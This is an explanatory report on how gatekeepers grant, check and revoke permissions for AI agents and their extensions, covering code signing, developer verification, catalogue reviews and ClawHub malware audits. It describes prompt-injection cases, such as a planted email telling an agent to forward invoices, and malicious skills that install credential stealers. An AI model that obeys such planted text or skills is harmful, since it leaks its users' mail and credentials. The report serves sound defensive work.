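# Revocable Permissions for AI Agents and Their Extensions

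## What is being permitted, and who decides

Phones, computers and web browsers run code that their makers didn't write. Those makers set rules about which outside code may run. They check who published it, examine it, allow some exceptions, and withdraw approval when something goes wrong. A gatekeeper is whoever can grant, refuse or withdraw such a permission, and revocation is the withdrawal of a permission granted earlier.

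AI agents now need the same kind of rules. An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools on someone's behalf. People let agents read their mail, sign in to their accounts and spend their money, so someone has to decide what an agent may load, what it may do, and when it has to stop.

### How an agent differs from an app

OpenAI's dots are a current example. *Introducing dots* (29 September 2026) presented them as always-on agents, and the Japanese edition, *dots のご紹介* (2026), adds that each has its own cloud computer and can reach more than 4,000 apps through plugins. In *OpenAI’s Dots*, an early hands-on account, Voorhees describes a new dot that could at first use only its own virtual computer and whatever he had allowed it from his ChatGPT account, and that asked for more access when a task required it. OpenAI opened dots to Plus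 subscribers in December. Its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television its owner bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves. Meta's rival agent, Muse, also sends email and makes payments through other apps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps To Send Emails* (2026).

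The model put the steps of the television refund together itself, without anyone at OpenAI having written a feature for it. This is the main difference from an ordinary app. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) explains that in conventional software, programmers fix in code which component can call which, and they keep that control logic separate from untrusted data. An agent works out its steps at run time from natural language that mixes the user's instructions with whatever the agent has read so far.

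Permission to do a task one way need not cover doing it another way. Zhou and Zhang imagine an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records and send it to a named recipient. It can process the records locally or pass them to a hosted service. Both methods produce the report, but the second also discloses the records to the service. A user who asked for a report may never have considered whether to allow that.

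Text that an agent reads can also change what it does. In prompt injection, someone plants text to try to redirect the agent, such as a line in an email asking any AI assistant to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that an agent needs authority to read an inbox, which is also a source of hostile instructions. They treat prompt injection as a way around authorisation, a variant of what security researchers call the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it for someone who has none. In the email example, the sender cannot open the victim's mailbox and relies on the agent's access instead.

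An agent cannot ignore what it reads, because most of its usefulness comes from reading. Zhou and Zhang therefore separate influence from authority. A retrieved document may supply facts for the report, and a trusted directory may supply the recipient's correct address, but neither may approve sending the report to anyone else. Models do not reliably make this distinction. OpenAI has safeguards against instructions hidden in web pages, but it acknowledges that some could still get through, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026).

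### Tools, servers, skills and plugins

A tool is one operation that an agent can call, such as "send mail". The model receives a description of each tool available to it. To use one, it writes a structured request containing the tool's name and the details, such as the recipient, subject and text of a message. The program around the model executes the request and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing its next step. Surapani and colleagues count every such request as an event that needs authorisation, whether it reads or writes data. They cite a survey of public repositories that found 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026.

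Most people who write tools do not build agents, so the two sides need a common way to connect. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for this. An MCP server, which some products call a connector, is a service that offers tools to agents through the protocol. If the server runs on its publisher's own machines, the publisher can update its behaviour independently, as OpenAI notes in *Plugin architecture*. A tool can therefore change after a user installs it, without a new download.

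A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. In OpenAI's version, the main file sets out when to use a workflow, which steps to follow and what a good result looks like. A skill does not have to connect to any outside service. Because the agent is meant to follow the skill's instructions, a malicious skill is similar to prompt injection, except that someone chose to install it.

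In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a plugin is a package that can contain skills, an MCP server or both, along with commands that run automatically at set points. OpenAI uses "app" for the part that links ChatGPT to an outside service such as Slack. An "extension" is any third-party addition to an agent, including plugins, skills, connectors and MCP servers.

### Four decisions behind one word

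"Permission" can mean several different things. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists six separate controls for a company's workspace, from whether a plugin is available at all to when ChatGPT must ask before using an action. For most purposes, four questions are enough: whether a catalogue may list an extension, whether someone may install it, whether a particular action may run, and whether the authority granted may continue.

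Five kinds of gatekeeper can have a say:

- the platform, meaning the company or project that runs the agent or the catalogue;
- the employer's administrator, where the agent belongs to a workplace account;
- the user;
- the website or service on which the agent acts, such as a mail provider;
- the state, which can forbid a kind of extension or action outright, or order any of the others to withdraw one.

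Platforms mostly decide which extensions are listed. The Model Context Protocol project launched a preview of its official catalogue, the MCP Registry, in September 2025. The registry holds information that server makers report about themselves, and others can build narrower catalogues on top of it, such as a public marketplace for one agent or a private list inside a company. The registry's maintainers can block an entry and remove it retroactively if it contains spam or malicious code or impersonates a legitimate service. OpenAI runs its own directory and gives some plugins an "OpenAI Verified" badge after checking them for quality, reliability and usefulness, though OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* cautions that the badge does not replace an organisation's own security review. A catalogue may also require signing, a cryptographic mark that shows which key approved a file and that the file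 has not changed since. Revoking a listing, or delisting, stops new users from finding the extension, but copies already installed may keep working.

The user and the employer also make decisions at installation. An administrator of a ChatGPT workspace can offer a plugin to staff, disable it, or install it automatically for everyone or for one role, so an employee may have a plugin she did not choose. Installing the plugin does not by itself give it access to her mailbox. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* explains that even after an administrator adds a custom MCP app, each user must link her own account before the app will work. Some other apps use a connection that the administrator has set up for everyone. Where the platform permits sideloading, which means installing code without the gatekeeper's normal approval, a user can install an extension that no catalogue lists. Revoking an installation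 means uninstalling or disabling the extension, and these can have different effects. If an administrator disables the app inside a ChatGPT plugin, the plugin may stay in place, and any of its skills that do not need the app may keep working.

The third decision comes up each time the agent calls a tool. Zhou and Zhang distinguish the availability of a tool, which shows what an agent can call, from authorisation, which governs what it is allowed to do. Users tend to confuse the two. ChatGPT can be set to ask before every use of an app, to read without asking, to take low-risk actions without asking, or to do everything without asking. OpenAI labels the last option as carrying elevated risk and leaves it out of the standard account-wide menu. Its examples of actions that may need extra review include sending an email, deleting a file, changing who can see a document and making a purchase.

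The service an agent connects to also decides what the agent may do. A mail provider shows its own authorisation screen and grants a scope, the stated limit of a permission, such as "read mail" without "send mail". Websites can block or admit an agent's browser, and OpenAI's help index, *ChatGPT*, includes a guide for site owners who want to admit the company's cloud browser. Revoking permission for an action affects only future calls, so it does not undo a message the agent has already sent.

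Continuing authority is the easiest of the four to overlook because it lasts without anyone having to act. Xcelcor reports that once a dot signs in to a website with its owner's approval, it stays signed in until the session expires or the owner clears the cookies. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users set up a task that runs whenever a message arrives in Gmail. They can stop the task by pausing or deleting it, or disconnect Gmail, which ends the related monitoring of the mailbox. An agent's autonomy level is how much it may do before a person must approve or check it, and a gatekeeper can raise or lower that level without changing any individual tool.

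To revoke continuing authority, someone has to find every place it is held. Changing a permission setting in ChatGPT does not remove the access that the mail provider granted. Disconnecting the account stops future access through it, but OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* adds that other connections can remain active and that saved files and memories do not disappear automatically. Employers can ask OpenAI to restrict app connections, but OpenAI says that one such restriction does not automatically disconnect existing ones. Authority over work already in progress is harder to revoke. Zhou and Zhang mention a message that is still in a queue after the person who approved it has changed her mind. A person or a program has to notice that change before the message is sent.

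In ChatGPT, any one gatekeeper can block an action, even if the others allow it. A user's saved approval does not override her employer's restrictions or the mail provider's limits, and the provider's authorisation does not override the employer's restrictions. When revoking permission, each gatekeeper withdraws only what it granted, so a user who turns off sending in her agent's settings does not change what the mail provider would accept from the agent.

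### An invented example: the mail plugin

In an invented example that every later step also uses, a small company publishes a mail plugin whose MCP server offers three tools: "search mail", "save draft" and "send mail". A user installs it so that her agent can handle routine correspondence. Real plugins are similar. OpenAI's *Plugins and skills* describes the company's Gmail plugin, which finds emails, pulls out details and drafts replies.

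The three tools carry different risks. "Search mail" exposes private messages to the agent and exposes the agent to whatever strangers have written in them. "Save draft" changes the mailbox, but the result stays there until a person sends or deletes it. "Send mail" moves information out of the mailbox for good. If a planted message tells the agent to forward the user's invoices, the agent can read the instruction through "search mail" and follow it through "send mail". An agent with only the first two tools might still draft the harmful email, but it would stay in the drafts folder for the user to find.

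| Decision | What it means for the mail plugin | Who can decide | What revoking it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| May it be listed? | The catalogue shows the plugin to people looking for one | Platform, state | New users stop finding it; installed copies may keep working |
| May it be installed? | The user or her employer adds it to the agent | User, administrator, platform, state | The agent loses the three tools; the mail provider's grant may need separate removal |
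| May this action run? | The agent calls "send mail" with one text for one recipient | User, administrator, platform, mail provider, state | Later calls fail or wait for approval; mail already sent stays sent |
| May this authority continue? | The plugin can still reach the mailbox next month, with nobody watching | User, administrator, platform, mail provider, state | The connection closes, and queued messages stop or need fresh approval |

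### Three standards

A measure that does well on one count can do badly on another, so each later step faces the same three tests.

Harm prevented is the damage a measure stops, compared with the damage that still gets through. It depends partly on how soon the measure takes effect. Delisting a mail plugin a week after it starts copying invoices protects people who would have installed it later, but does little for those whose invoices it has already copied.

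User choice covers whether a user can install what she wants, refuse what she does not want, and change her mind later, and how much effort this takes. An agent that asks before each mailbox search leaves every decision to her, but it may ask so often that she stops reading the questions.

Judging a control by the power it gives the gatekeeper means looking at what else the gatekeeper could do with it. If a platform can switch off "send mail" in every copy of a plugin overnight, it could stop a plugin that steals invoices, but it could also disable one that competes with its own mail product. In both cases, users would see only that the tool had stopped working. It therefore matters who holds the switch, whether they have to give a reason, and whether the publisher or the user can appeal.

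## Checking who published an extension

A gatekeeper has to know who published a mail plugin before withdrawing it or hearing the publisher's appeal. Most platforms use a signature to tie the file to a cryptographic key, and an identity check to tie that key to a person, a company or a web domain.

### How code signing works

Kim, Kwon and Dumitras (2017), in *Certified Malware*, describe the process as Windows uses it:

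1. The publisher generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone.
2. It applies to a certificate authority, a company that vouches for publishers' identities. The authority checks the applicant and issues a certificate, which contains the publisher's name and public key and carries the authority's own signature.
3. When a program is ready, the publisher computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The publisher signs the hash with the private key and ships the signature and certificate with the program.
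4. The user's machine computes the hash again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches.
5. The machine then follows the chain of certificates. An authority's own certificate may carry the signature of another authority, and the chain has to end at a root certificate that the machine already trusts.

Certificates expire, so a publisher can add a timestamp from a separate authority. The timestamp shows that the publisher signed the program while the certificate was valid, so the program's signature stays valid after the certificate expires.

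If every step succeeds, the user knows that someone holding that private key signed this exact file. The name attached to the key is only as reliable as the authority's check of the publisher's identity. The signature will verify even if the program copies her invoices, because these steps don't check what the program does.

An honest publisher can also sign malicious code without knowing it. Kim and colleagues traced Induc, a virus that altered the files of the programming tool Delphi. Programs built on an infected machine then contained the virus, and their developers signed and shipped them. The virus reached 93,016 machines in the data, only 180 of which were used to build Delphi software.

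Signing is more useful for updates, because a machine can automatically accept a new version if it is signed with the same certificate as the old one. An attacker who takes over a download site then still needs the publisher's key to replace the program unnoticed.

### What Apple adds

For Mac apps from outside the App Store, Apple issues the certificate, called a Developer ID, so the platform and the certificate authority are the same company. Apple's default settings also require notarization, a malware scan separate from the signature. According to Apple's *App code signing process in macOS*, notarization shows that Apple received a copy of the software and found no known malware.

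The scan is automated and usually takes less than an hour. If it finds nothing, Apple issues a ticket that the developer can attach to the app, and macOS looks for the ticket when a user first opens the app. Plug-ins that Mac apps load from the internet also need a ticket, unless the user explicitly approves one without it. Apple's *Notarizing macOS software before distribution* stresses that this process is not App Review, the company's examination of apps for the App Store. Malware that the scanner does not recognise can still get a ticket.

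Users can find it hard to tell why a check failed. According to Apple's *Notarization*, they see an alert that Apple could not verify the app is free of malware. The alert is the same whether the developer never submitted the app or someone altered it after signing, and an incomplete download can also trigger it. Users therefore can't distinguish a harmless hobby project from a tampered program without further checks.

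### Google's case for knowing the developer

Google is tightening its identity requirement for Android developers. The change took effect on 30 September 2026 for participating app stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, reports that the worldwide rollout will start in January 2027 with seven distributors and expand over several months to every source of apps.

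Google's *Android developer verification* describes how a developer opens an account, proves her identity with official documents, and registers each app's package name, the unique identifier Android uses for it. To prove that an existing app is hers, she copies a piece of text unique to her account into an app file, signs the file with the app's private key, and uploads it. Only someone with that key can produce that signature, so Google can link the app to a legal identity.

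Frey (2025), in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, makes Google's case for the requirement. She compares it to an airport ID check, which confirms who a traveller is, while bags are screened separately. Her main argument is that registering developers' identities makes them more accountable, because it is harder for someone to return under a new name after Google removes their harmful app. She adds that scammers use anonymity to impersonate real developers and copy their branding.

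Frey's evidence is that Google found over 50 times more malware from apps sideloaded from the internet than from apps on Google Play. The figure had risen to 90 times in Google's 2026 announcement, according to daily.dev's summary. Neither number isolates the effect of identity checks, because Google also reviews the apps on Play. Google Play has required verification since 2023, and Frey writes that this has helped, but she doesn't quantify the effect.

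The requirement is harder on some developers than others. Google's *Understanding Android developer verification* lists a $25 fee for a full account outside Google Play. An organisation also needs a D-U-N-S number, a free business identifier that can take up to 28 days to obtain. Students and hobbyists can avoid both the fee and the government ID with a limited account. Google recently raised the cap on these accounts from 20 devices to 50, but developers who want to reach more devices will have to identify themselves.

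Developers who want to stay anonymous lose more from Android's registration requirement. Google says it will handle government requests for information under its existing legal process, so a government can ask for the name behind an app. That record puts a developer at risk if her government dislikes her software, even if Google handles it carefully. She can stay unregistered and rely on users willing to use Android's special route for unverified apps. The Keep Android Open campaign objects to registration, the contract, the fee and the ID requirement, but it overlooks this route when it claims there is no opt-out.

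F-Droid, a catalogue of free and open-source Android apps, has a different problem because independent volunteers write the apps it distributes. According to heise online's *F-Droid*, the project said it could not force these volunteers to register or take over the identity of their apps, and predicted that the registration rule would end F-Droid in its current form. Google has since published a guide to registering apps on open-source catalogues. The guide helps maintainers who are willing to register, but doesn't address F-Droid's concern about those who aren't.

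Pogorelec reports that registered apps already make up over 99% of Android installs. Popular apps account for most installs, so many small apps could still be unregistered.

### What agent platforms check

OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* requires publishers to verify their legal identity as an individual or business, and the directory then shows the verified name. If the plugin connects to a remote MCP server, the publisher must also prove control of the domain by placing a token from OpenAI at a set address on the server's domain or an eligible parent domain. OpenAI checks that the token there matches exactly. An impostor may know the server's address but normally cannot put a file on it. The public links in the listing must also identify the same publisher.

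The official MCP Registry does not ask publishers for a legal identity. A publisher who logs in through GitHub can use names that start with "io.github." and her username, such as "io.github.alice". To publish under a company's domain, she puts a public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website, then proves that she holds the matching private key. The registry also checks that publishers control any packages they point to, according to Glama (2026). According to StackOne, a remote server listed under a domain must run on that domain or one of its subdomains.

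These rules let people publish under a pseudonym, but control of a domain does not show which company is behind it. Anyone can buy a domain that resembles a well-known mail provider's and pass the test, because they do control it.

Shared accounts are another weak point. The Model Context Protocol project now lets only an owner of a GitHub organisation publish under the organisation's name, because ordinary members could otherwise publish servers under that name or overwrite existing ones. In Progressive Robot's *Q&A with the Mac notary service team*, Apple's notary team similarly warns developers that attackers may pose as consultants or employees and ask to join a developer's team, which they can do without setting up a false company or stealing a key.

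| Scheme | What the publisher has to prove | What the scheme checks in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Developer ID with notarization | Possession of a key that matches an Apple-issued certificate | Known malware and signing faults |
| Android developer verification, full account | Legal identity and possession of each app's key | Nothing at this stage |
| OpenAI plugin directory | Legal identity, and control of the domain for a remote server | The uploaded package and the server's tool descriptions |
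| MCP Registry | Control of a GitHub account or domain, and of any listed package | Nothing; package stores and other catalogues do the scanning |

### Why a signed description does not cover a remote server

Some entries in the MCP Registry point to a package, such as version 1.2.0 of a weather server on npm, a public store of code. The user's machine downloads the package, so it can hash the file and compare the hash with what the publisher signed.

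Other entries point to a web address. The server's code then stays on the publisher's computers, so the user's machine has nothing to hash.

Suppose the mail company signs a description of "send mail" in which it promises to send a message to the recipients the user has named. A month later, the company changes the server so that it also sends a hidden copy to another address. The description has not changed, so its signature still verifies. The encrypted connection does not reveal the change either, because it authenticates the company's domain, not the program running there.

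OpenAI scans listed servers every day and can hold back a changed tool description. Comparing descriptions doesn't reveal a change to the code if the publisher leaves the description alone. Changes to skills are easier to track because the publisher has to upload a new package to make them. For a remote server, an identity check can show the user who is responsible for the hidden copy, but not that the copy exists.

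### How often the checks fail

The best evidence comes from Windows, where researchers have been able to collect large numbers of signed malicious files. Kim and colleagues started with Symantec antivirus reports from 10.9 million computers. They narrowed these to 153,853 signed files and counted a file as malware only if at least 20 antivirus products flagged it and few of them labelled it as merely unwanted software, such as adware. This left 325 files.

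Of these, 189 had proper signatures, which attackers had made with 111 different certificates. The researchers inferred how the attackers got each certificate. If it had signed both harmless and malicious programs, they suspected that someone had stolen the key from a legitimate publisher. If it had signed only malware, they suspected that the attacker had obtained it directly from an authority. In those cases, they searched business directories to see whether the named company existed.

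They attributed 72 of the 111 certificates to stolen keys, 22 to attackers posing as real companies, and 5 to shell companies. Three more belonged to developers with infected machines. One of the impersonated companies was a Korean delivery service, which had no obvious reason to sign software. Certificate authorities had revoked only 27 of the 111.

The other 136 files had faulty signatures, often because an attacker had copied a signature from another program. Software that checks signatures properly should reject a copied one at once, because its hash does not match the file. But when Kim and colleagues copied signatures onto five samples of ransomware, 34 antivirus products that had caught the originals missed at least one altered copy.

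The strict malware threshold made the 2017 sample reliable but small. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 3.2 million signed malicious files and 43,286 abused certificates in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*. Most of the malware among these files had invalid signatures, which Windows can detect. Another 228,206 malware files carried signatures from 11,797 certificates issued by publicly trusted authorities. Authorities had revoked 17.56% of those certificates, a lower share than in the 2017 study. Of the 228,206 files, 91,346 still passed Microsoft's verification tool.

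It is less clear whether stolen keys or false identities now cause more of the abuse. Zhao and colleagues relied mainly on the reasons authorities publish for revoking certificates, and could assign a cause to only about 5% of the certificates used to sign malware.

Their evidence on repeat offenders is directly relevant to Google's argument. In one case, the certificate authority Sectigo revoked an attacker's first two certificates, then issued the same attacker 16 more under false identities. Attackers also seemed to favour countries whose company records are easier to exploit. Armenia, for example, ranked 85th for publishers of harmless software but in the top three for invented identities.

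Charging more for certificates would probably not keep attackers out. Zhao and colleagues found no significant relationship between what the ten largest certificate authorities charged for a standard one-year certificate and how many of their certificates attackers abused. A fee of a few hundred dollars would, however, deter a hobbyist who earns nothing from her software.

On Windows, an applicant whom one authority refuses can try another. Google keeps a single register, which makes it easier to notice the same person coming back, but a developer whom Google wrongly refuses has no other register to turn to. The Sectigo case suggests that the advantage of a single register is limited, since the attacker kept going back to the same authority.

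### What to require of the mail plugin

The mail plugin handles private correspondence, so a public catalogue has good reason to require that its publisher be a verified person or business. Removing the "send mail" permission would not change this, because a remote server that can search a mailbox can also keep a copy of whatever it finds. An unverified hobbyist could still share such a plugin with a few people who know her, much as Android's limited accounts allow.

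A company that publishes a plugin should pass a domain challenge for its server, and its website and support address should use the same domain. The company should sign any part of the plugin that runs on the user's machine. If the plugin gets a new owner or its server moves to another address, the catalogue should repeat the checks, because the original approval applied to the previous owner or address.

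Many false identities can be detected from the name. Zhao and colleagues found certificates in which applicants had replaced a capital "I" with a lowercase "l", or an ordinary space with a different character that looks the same. More often, applicants changed the capitalisation or the abbreviation for "limited company". A catalogue can catch many of these changes by converting names to a standard form and comparing them with those of listed and banned publishers. An impersonator may use a real company's exact name, so a reviewer should also check whether the company makes software at all, and contact it using details that did not come from the application.

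When an attacker signs an extension with a stolen key, the user has no such clues, because the publisher's name is correct. The publisher may not notice either. When Kim and colleagues wrote to companies whose certificates had signed malware, five of the eight that replied had not known about it. Apple's notary service keeps a record of the software that anyone submits under a developer's key. If the mail plugin's catalogue did the same, the company could check the record for versions it had never made.

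## Reviewing an extension, and reviewing it again after changes

Identity checks establish whom to contact about a mail plugin, but learning what the plugin does requires examining it. People or software can do this review before or after a catalogue lists the extension.

App stores set the pattern for reviewing extensions. A developer submits an app, usually with a demo account if users have to sign in. Software scans the file, a reviewer may check the app against the store's rules by trying it, and updates are reviewed too. The process works best when all of the app's code is in the file. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 90,000 add-ons for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which found that vetting was weak and that publishers could change the software on their own servers after Amazon had approved an add-on. In browser stores, many extensions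 that broke the rules resembled ones the stores had already vetted, and stayed available after researchers discovered them.

Agent skills are also difficult to review because they are mostly ordinary prose. A reviewer has to judge what a capable agent would do after reading a skill, which depends on what else the agent can access.

### How four catalogues review extensions

OpenAI asks the most of publishers before listing. When a publisher uploads a plugin, software checks the package, scans any skills, connects to the MCP server and reads its list of tools. The publisher has to fix some errors before submitting, but can leave other findings for the review team to consider. For a plugin with an MCP server, OpenAI also wants:

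- a test account with sample data, which a reviewer can open without a text-message code;
- five positive test cases, each with a prompt, the tools the agent should call and the expected result;
- three negative test cases, in which the plugin should not do what the prompt asks;
- a video of the plugin handling the test cases.

A positive case for the mail plugin might be "find my accountant's latest invoice", which should lead to a call to "search mail". OpenAI's sample negative case for a notes plugin is a request to delete all the user's notes.

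OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require every tool's description to match its behaviour. The publisher must also mark whether a tool only reads, whether it can do something irreversible, and whether it can reach arbitrary destinations. "Send mail" would count as potentially destructive, because nobody can reliably take a message back. A plugin may not hide several operations behind one general-purpose tool, because reviewers could not then examine each one. The public directory also rejects packages with commands that run automatically at set points, though publishers can still distribute such packages for manual installation in Codex.

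Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists most connectors after a lighter check, in which software scans the submitted server for compliance with the directory's policy. The connector normally appears with a "Community" label. Anthropic then selects some connectors that look highly useful to Claude users for a closer review, which publishers cannot apply for. People test each tool, and a connector that passes becomes "Verified".

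Anthropic cautions that Verified status is not a security audit and that a developer can change the tools after review. Once a user connects a Community connector, its tools get the same access as a Verified connector's. Since Anthropic chooses candidates for Verified status by usefulness, a little-known mail connector could remain at Community level while reading the same mailboxes as a popular one.

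Anthropic's rules for the text of an extension are stricter than its labels suggest. Anthropic rejects any tool that both reads and writes, and any description that tells Claude how to behave. It also forbids extensions from telling Claude to fetch behavioural instructions from an outside source. A reviewer can enforce that last rule without proving that anyone meant harm, because the reviewer only has to notice that the extension depends on instructions someone could change later.

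ClawHub is the public catalogue of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became very popular in early 2026. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), publishers at first needed only a file of instructions and an account more than a week old.

In February 2026, after researchers had reported hundreds of malicious skills, ClawHub began working with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google. According to The Hacker News, ClawHub looks up a hash of each skill in VirusTotal's database, and if there is no match, VirusTotal analyses the skill with a language model. ClawHub automatically approves skills judged benign, attaches a warning to those judged suspicious, and blocks downloads of those judged malicious. It said it would also rescan every active skill daily.

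ClawHub has since extended this into ClawScan, which uses three scanners. VirusTotal collects results from about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services. A static analyser searches the skill's files, without running them, for dangerous patterns. SkillSpector, made by the chip company NVIDIA, looks for instructions that give an agent too much authority or expose private data. A language model weighs the scanners' results along with information about the skill's origin, then gives the skill a final rating of clean, suspicious or malicious. None of the three scanners fully observes what an agent does when it uses the skill.

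The official MCP Registry advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". Its maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work. They leave up servers with security vulnerabilities and rely on package stores and other catalogues for closer checks, which those catalogues may not make. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found entries with dead links or no files. A configuration example on one catalogue, mcp.so, exposed a GitHub access token that still worked. Such a token could let a stranger take over the server behind a listing.

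| Catalogue | Review before listing | What a good result means | Review after listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated scans, then a review team with test cases and an account | The plugin met the guidelines when OpenAI reviewed it | Daily scan of the server's tools; a new upload for changed skills |
| Anthropic | Automated scan; people also test tools for the Verified label | Community: screened. Verified: tools tested and policy met | Ongoing reviews |
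| ClawHub | Three scanners and a verdict from a language model | The software found no serious concern | Daily rescans, announced in February 2026 |
| MCP Registry | No review of the server's code | Nothing about safety | Maintainers may remove malware, spam and broken servers |

### What audits of ClawHub found

The security company Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub just before the catalogue introduced scanning. Its researcher Oren Yomtov worked with his own OpenClaw agent and validated each finding himself. They found 341 malicious skills, about 12% of the total, and 335 appeared to come from a single campaign.

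The campaign's skills posed as everyday tools, such as video summarisers and cryptocurrency trackers. Seventeen claimed to connect to Google services such as Gmail and Calendar. Their instructions told users to install a "prerequisite", which was malware that stole passwords and other credentials. Because the malware was hosted on another website, a scan of the skill's own files could miss it. Two skills outside the campaign worked as advertised but had a backdoor among hundreds of lines of ordinary code.

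By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among the more than 10,700 on ClawHub. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share had fallen below 8% because ClawHub was growing even faster.

A few attackers who upload many skills can raise such a percentage. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports another analysis from early February that traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. ClawHub could have removed all of them by banning those accounts. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a study of 6,309 skills, notes that publishers in its sample from the skillsmp marketplace had 4.1 listings each on average, so a rate per skill partly reflects how much each publisher had uploaded.

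Other studies give very different figures, mostly because they count different things. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand in a historical copy of ClawHub. This is an undercount, because the researchers did not have time to check everything their scanner flagged. An earlier audit, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills, as summarised in *SkillProbe* (2026). But an honest developer can write a vulnerable skill, for example by storing a password carelessly. The audit used data from December 2025 and warns that marketplaces had probably already removed some malicious skills.

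The marketplaces' own warnings vary just as widely. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that ClawHub marked 46.8% of its skills as suspicious, Skills.sh 23% and SkillsDirectory 6%. These marketplaces use different scanners, so the figures cannot show which is safest. In Koc and colleagues' snapshot of ClawHub from 31 May, 25,504 of 67,453 skills (38%) were rated suspicious and only 206 (about 0.3%) malicious.

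Scanning probably stopped many copies of known malware, but some malicious skills remained available. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found five that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026. Two delivered password-stealing malware using much the same false prerequisite that Koi had described months earlier. One had a "Pass" from ClawHub, and the other had no verdict yet. A third used a file too large for many scanners to process. Another security company had exposed it in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

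The remaining two contained no conventional malware. One claimed to give impartial financial advice but sent users to products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommended products at any time without updating the skill. The other had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency so that its operator could buy a token at a lower price before they did. A reviewer would have to understand who profited from either scheme to recognise it.

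OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 described only five skills, so the count does not show how often ClawHub's scanners miss malicious ones. Unit 42 is also not an independent check on Koi, because Palo Alto Networks promotes Koi's product on the same page.

### Whether the scanners agree

ClawHub's three scanners seldom flag the same skill. Koc and colleagues found that only 468 skills, or 0.69% of the catalogue, were flagged by all three. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one.

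Much of this disagreement arises because the scanners inspect different things. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, while SkillSpector flagged 14. But SkillSpector flagged about three-quarters of the skills with a suspicious verdict, since it looks for excessive authority more than for known malware. If ClawHub blocked a skill only when both scanners flagged it, it would block at most 14 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict.

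These comparisons cannot show which scanner was right, because the final verdict came from a language model, nearly always OpenAI's GPT-5.5, that had seen the scanners' results. The researchers, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, acknowledge this and plan to add labels from human reviewers.

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, compared the scanners' results with human judgement. For 276 skills, they had the exact version the scanners had examined, and they sampled 180 of these. Two annotators with software security experience labelled each skill without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They decided that 69 of the 180 needed human review.

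After the sample was weighted to match the 276 skills, the best scanner flagged 61% of those that needed review and the worst flagged 22%. The annotators were looking for any definite concern, including one about privacy or money, so these figures are not detection rates for malware. A scanner may detect malware well and still miss a skill that shares too much private data. The results also cover only the 276 skills, which may not resemble the rest of ClawHub. But they show that a clean result from any one scanner does not mean a careful person would have no objection.

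Reviewers often have no feedback from other users to go on. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of ClawHub's skills had neither a star nor a comment. Of the skills whose text they could read, 85% mentioned a privileged ability, such as running commands or using credentials. A mention does not prove that an agent will use the ability or that the agent's settings allow it.

ClawHub is growing so fast that people would struggle to review everything by hand. Its listings rose from 33,399 to 65,175 over 91 days between March and June 2026, a net increase of about 350 a day. If a careful review took half an hour, ClawHub would need about 22 people working eight-hour days, seven days a week, to review just the new listings.

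### How rare malware produces false alarms

Even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms if malicious extensions are rare. Suppose a hypothetical scanner detects 90% of malicious extensions and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones.

In the catalogue that Koi examined, 341 of 2,857 skills were malicious. The scanner would catch about 307 of them and miss 34. It would also flag about 50 of the 2,516 harmless skills, so 86% of its 357 alarms would be correct.

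In a catalogue of 100,000 extensions, of which 100 are malicious, the same scanner would catch 90 and miss 10, but it would also flag 1,998 harmless extensions. Only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. The scanner is as accurate as before, but it has far more harmless extensions to flag by mistake.

If *p* is the share of extensions that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

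share of alarms that are correct = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

ClawHub in May 2026 falls between these two cases, if its 206 malicious verdicts are taken as the true number.

| Catalogue | Malicious | Caught | Missed | Harmless but flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub in Koi's first audit | 341 of 2,857 | 307 | 34 | 50 | 86% |
| ClawHub in May 2026, by its own verdicts | 206 of 67,453 | 185 | 21 | 1,345 | 12% |
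| Invented large catalogue | 100 of 100,000 | 90 | 10 | 1,998 | 4% |

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.09% for half of the alarms in the large catalogue to be correct. Improving detection would help much less, because a scanner that caught all 100 malicious extensions would still produce 1,998 false alarms.

Automatic blocking made more sense for ClawHub in February than it would in the large catalogue, where the gatekeeper would block about 22 harmless extensions for every malicious one. Until someone corrected each mistake, the harmless extension's publisher would lose users, and people who wanted it would have to do without.

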